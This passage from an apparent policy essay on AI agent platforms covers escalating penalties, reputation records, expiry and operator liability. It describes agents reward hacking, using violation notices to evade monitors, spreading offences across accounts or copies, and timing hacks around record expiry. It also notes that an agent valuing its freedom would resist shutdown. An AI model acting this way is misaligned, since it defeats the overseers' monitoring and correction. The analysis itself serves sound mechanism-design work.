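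A notice should also explain what the agent did wrong. An agent without memory can't learn this from experience, and a count of four violations alone gives it little to act on. But a detailed explanation of how the monitor caught a deliberate hack could help the agent avoid detection next time, as Mungan's model of learning offenders implies. The platform could name the rule the agent broke without describing the evidence.

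### New accounts and copies

Escalating penalties give an agent more reason to open a new account each time it repeats an offense. Under Ye and Steinhardt's escalating rule, an agent with three false reports and no true ones has a reputation of about 0.10. It would need 36 true reports to return to its starting level, while a new account begins at that level.

Johnson's answer is to make new accounts less valuable. A newcomer has the minimum voting weight and can't review others' work or file disputes until it has a track record, so an offender that starts again regains little of what it hoped to. Because these restrictions also burden honest newcomers, they have to be mild or short. If creating an account costs money or requires a verified operator, the platform can restrict newcomers less.

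A related problem is that an operator can run copies of the same agent under many accounts at once. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a first offence and doubles with each repeat. An agent caught ten times on one account receives a total penalty of 1,023, while ten copies caught once each receive a combined penalty of 10. A flat penalty gives the operator no such reason to spread offences across accounts.

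The platform could instead keep one record for all agents that run on the same model, but this would punish agents for what others do. All ten agents in the CoordX town ran on the same model, yet Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in the study described above. Its profile set it apart from the others. A shared record would have raised the penalty for the other nine agents, which rarely offended.

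A record for each operator fits better, since the operator chooses the model, writes the prompt and decides how many copies to run. But an operator can register under several names, and one that runs a thousand agents will collect more false alarms than one that runs two. The platform would have to compare the number of flags with the amount of work the agents do, as Rubinstein's proposal to punish only unreasonably bad records implies.

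### False accusations and expiry

Whoever keeps the record can abuse it. In the last of the CoordX studies, the ten agents belonged to three organisations, and the researchers scripted the one that hosted the platform to cheat. Over five runs, the host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and filed 55 false reports against the other organisations' agents. It upheld all of these reports, so innocent agents received 55 sanctions. When the other organisations checked each entry in a shared record themselves, the same false reports all failed.

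With six potential victims and 11 false reports per run, each innocent agent received about two sanctions on average. Under a doubling schedule, the second sanction would have been twice as large as the first. Escalation therefore gives agents more to gain from repeatedly framing a competitor, which makes it more important for someone other than the accuser to confirm each entry in the record.

A monitor's mistaken flags also accumulate, which is the main reason to let entries expire. Suppose the platform counts only flags from an agent's last 20 tasks and suspends the agent at four. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest work and its errors are independent, an honest agent has about a 1.6% chance of reaching four flags in any 20 tasks. An agent that hacks half the time, with a monitor that catches 80% of hacks, would collect about eight flags, so the rule separates the two quite well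 in the short run.

Over 1,000 tasks, however, the honest agent is more likely than not to be suspended at least once. This is tolerable if the suspension lasts a day and the record then clears, but it would be a serious flaw if the fourth flag led to a permanent ban. A platform that wants to ban agents should have a person or a better monitor review the flags first.

Johnson lets old evidence fade. Good and bad outcomes lose weight at the same rate, so an inactive agent's reputation stays the same, but new behaviour changes it faster. For example, an agent with a weight of 2 for good outcomes and 8 for bad ones has a reputation of 0.2. At the 1% per round used in Johnson's simulation, these weights shrink to about 0.7 and 2.9 after 100 inactive rounds. Five good outcomes would then raise the agent's reputation to 0.66, compared with 0.47 if the weights had not shrunk.

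Expiry also lets an agent time its offences. If an agent knows that its record clears after 20 clean tasks, it can hack, behave for 20 tasks and hack again at the lowest penalty. Firms with clean records behave this way in Harrington's model of inspections. One solution is to let the higher penalty expire before the extra monitoring does. An agent with an old offence would then face an ordinary penalty but a higher chance of detection.

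### Penalties for operators and developers

People fear fines, prison and disgrace, but an AI agent may care about none of them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns that making agents care about such penalties could backfire. An agent that valued its own money could have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. A platform that makes agents care about their records should expect some similar problems, because an agent that wants a clean record has a reason to tamper with it.

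Operators already respond to money, and they can often fix the cause of an offence. Anchor's operator could probably have prevented most of the agent's crimes by rewriting one part of its profile. Operators can also switch models, and in the purchasing experiment overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Johnson would notify the operator at the higher levels of the ladder, so that it could pause and repair the agent.

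The case for escalation here is closest to the case for the EPA's fines for polluters. Operators, like industrial plants, differ in how easily they can fix a problem, and they need time to do it. A penalty that grows until they have made the repair therefore suits them better than one based only on the number of flags.

Developers also face civil penalties under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so it rises only once. The law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and even the higher maximum is less than 0.6% of that revenue.

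Under this law, penalties can rise for repeat violations by the developer, not the model. A developer can violate the law by failing to publish a safety framework or to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a second failure to report can raise the penalty. A second reward hack by the same model doesn't raise it, because an ordinary hack would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident.

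That choice of offence matters more than the size of the increase. Because the law penalises failing to report a serious incident, a developer that discovers one can reduce its risk by disclosing it. If the law instead fined developers for every hack they detected, with a larger fine each time, they would have a reason to stop looking for hacks.
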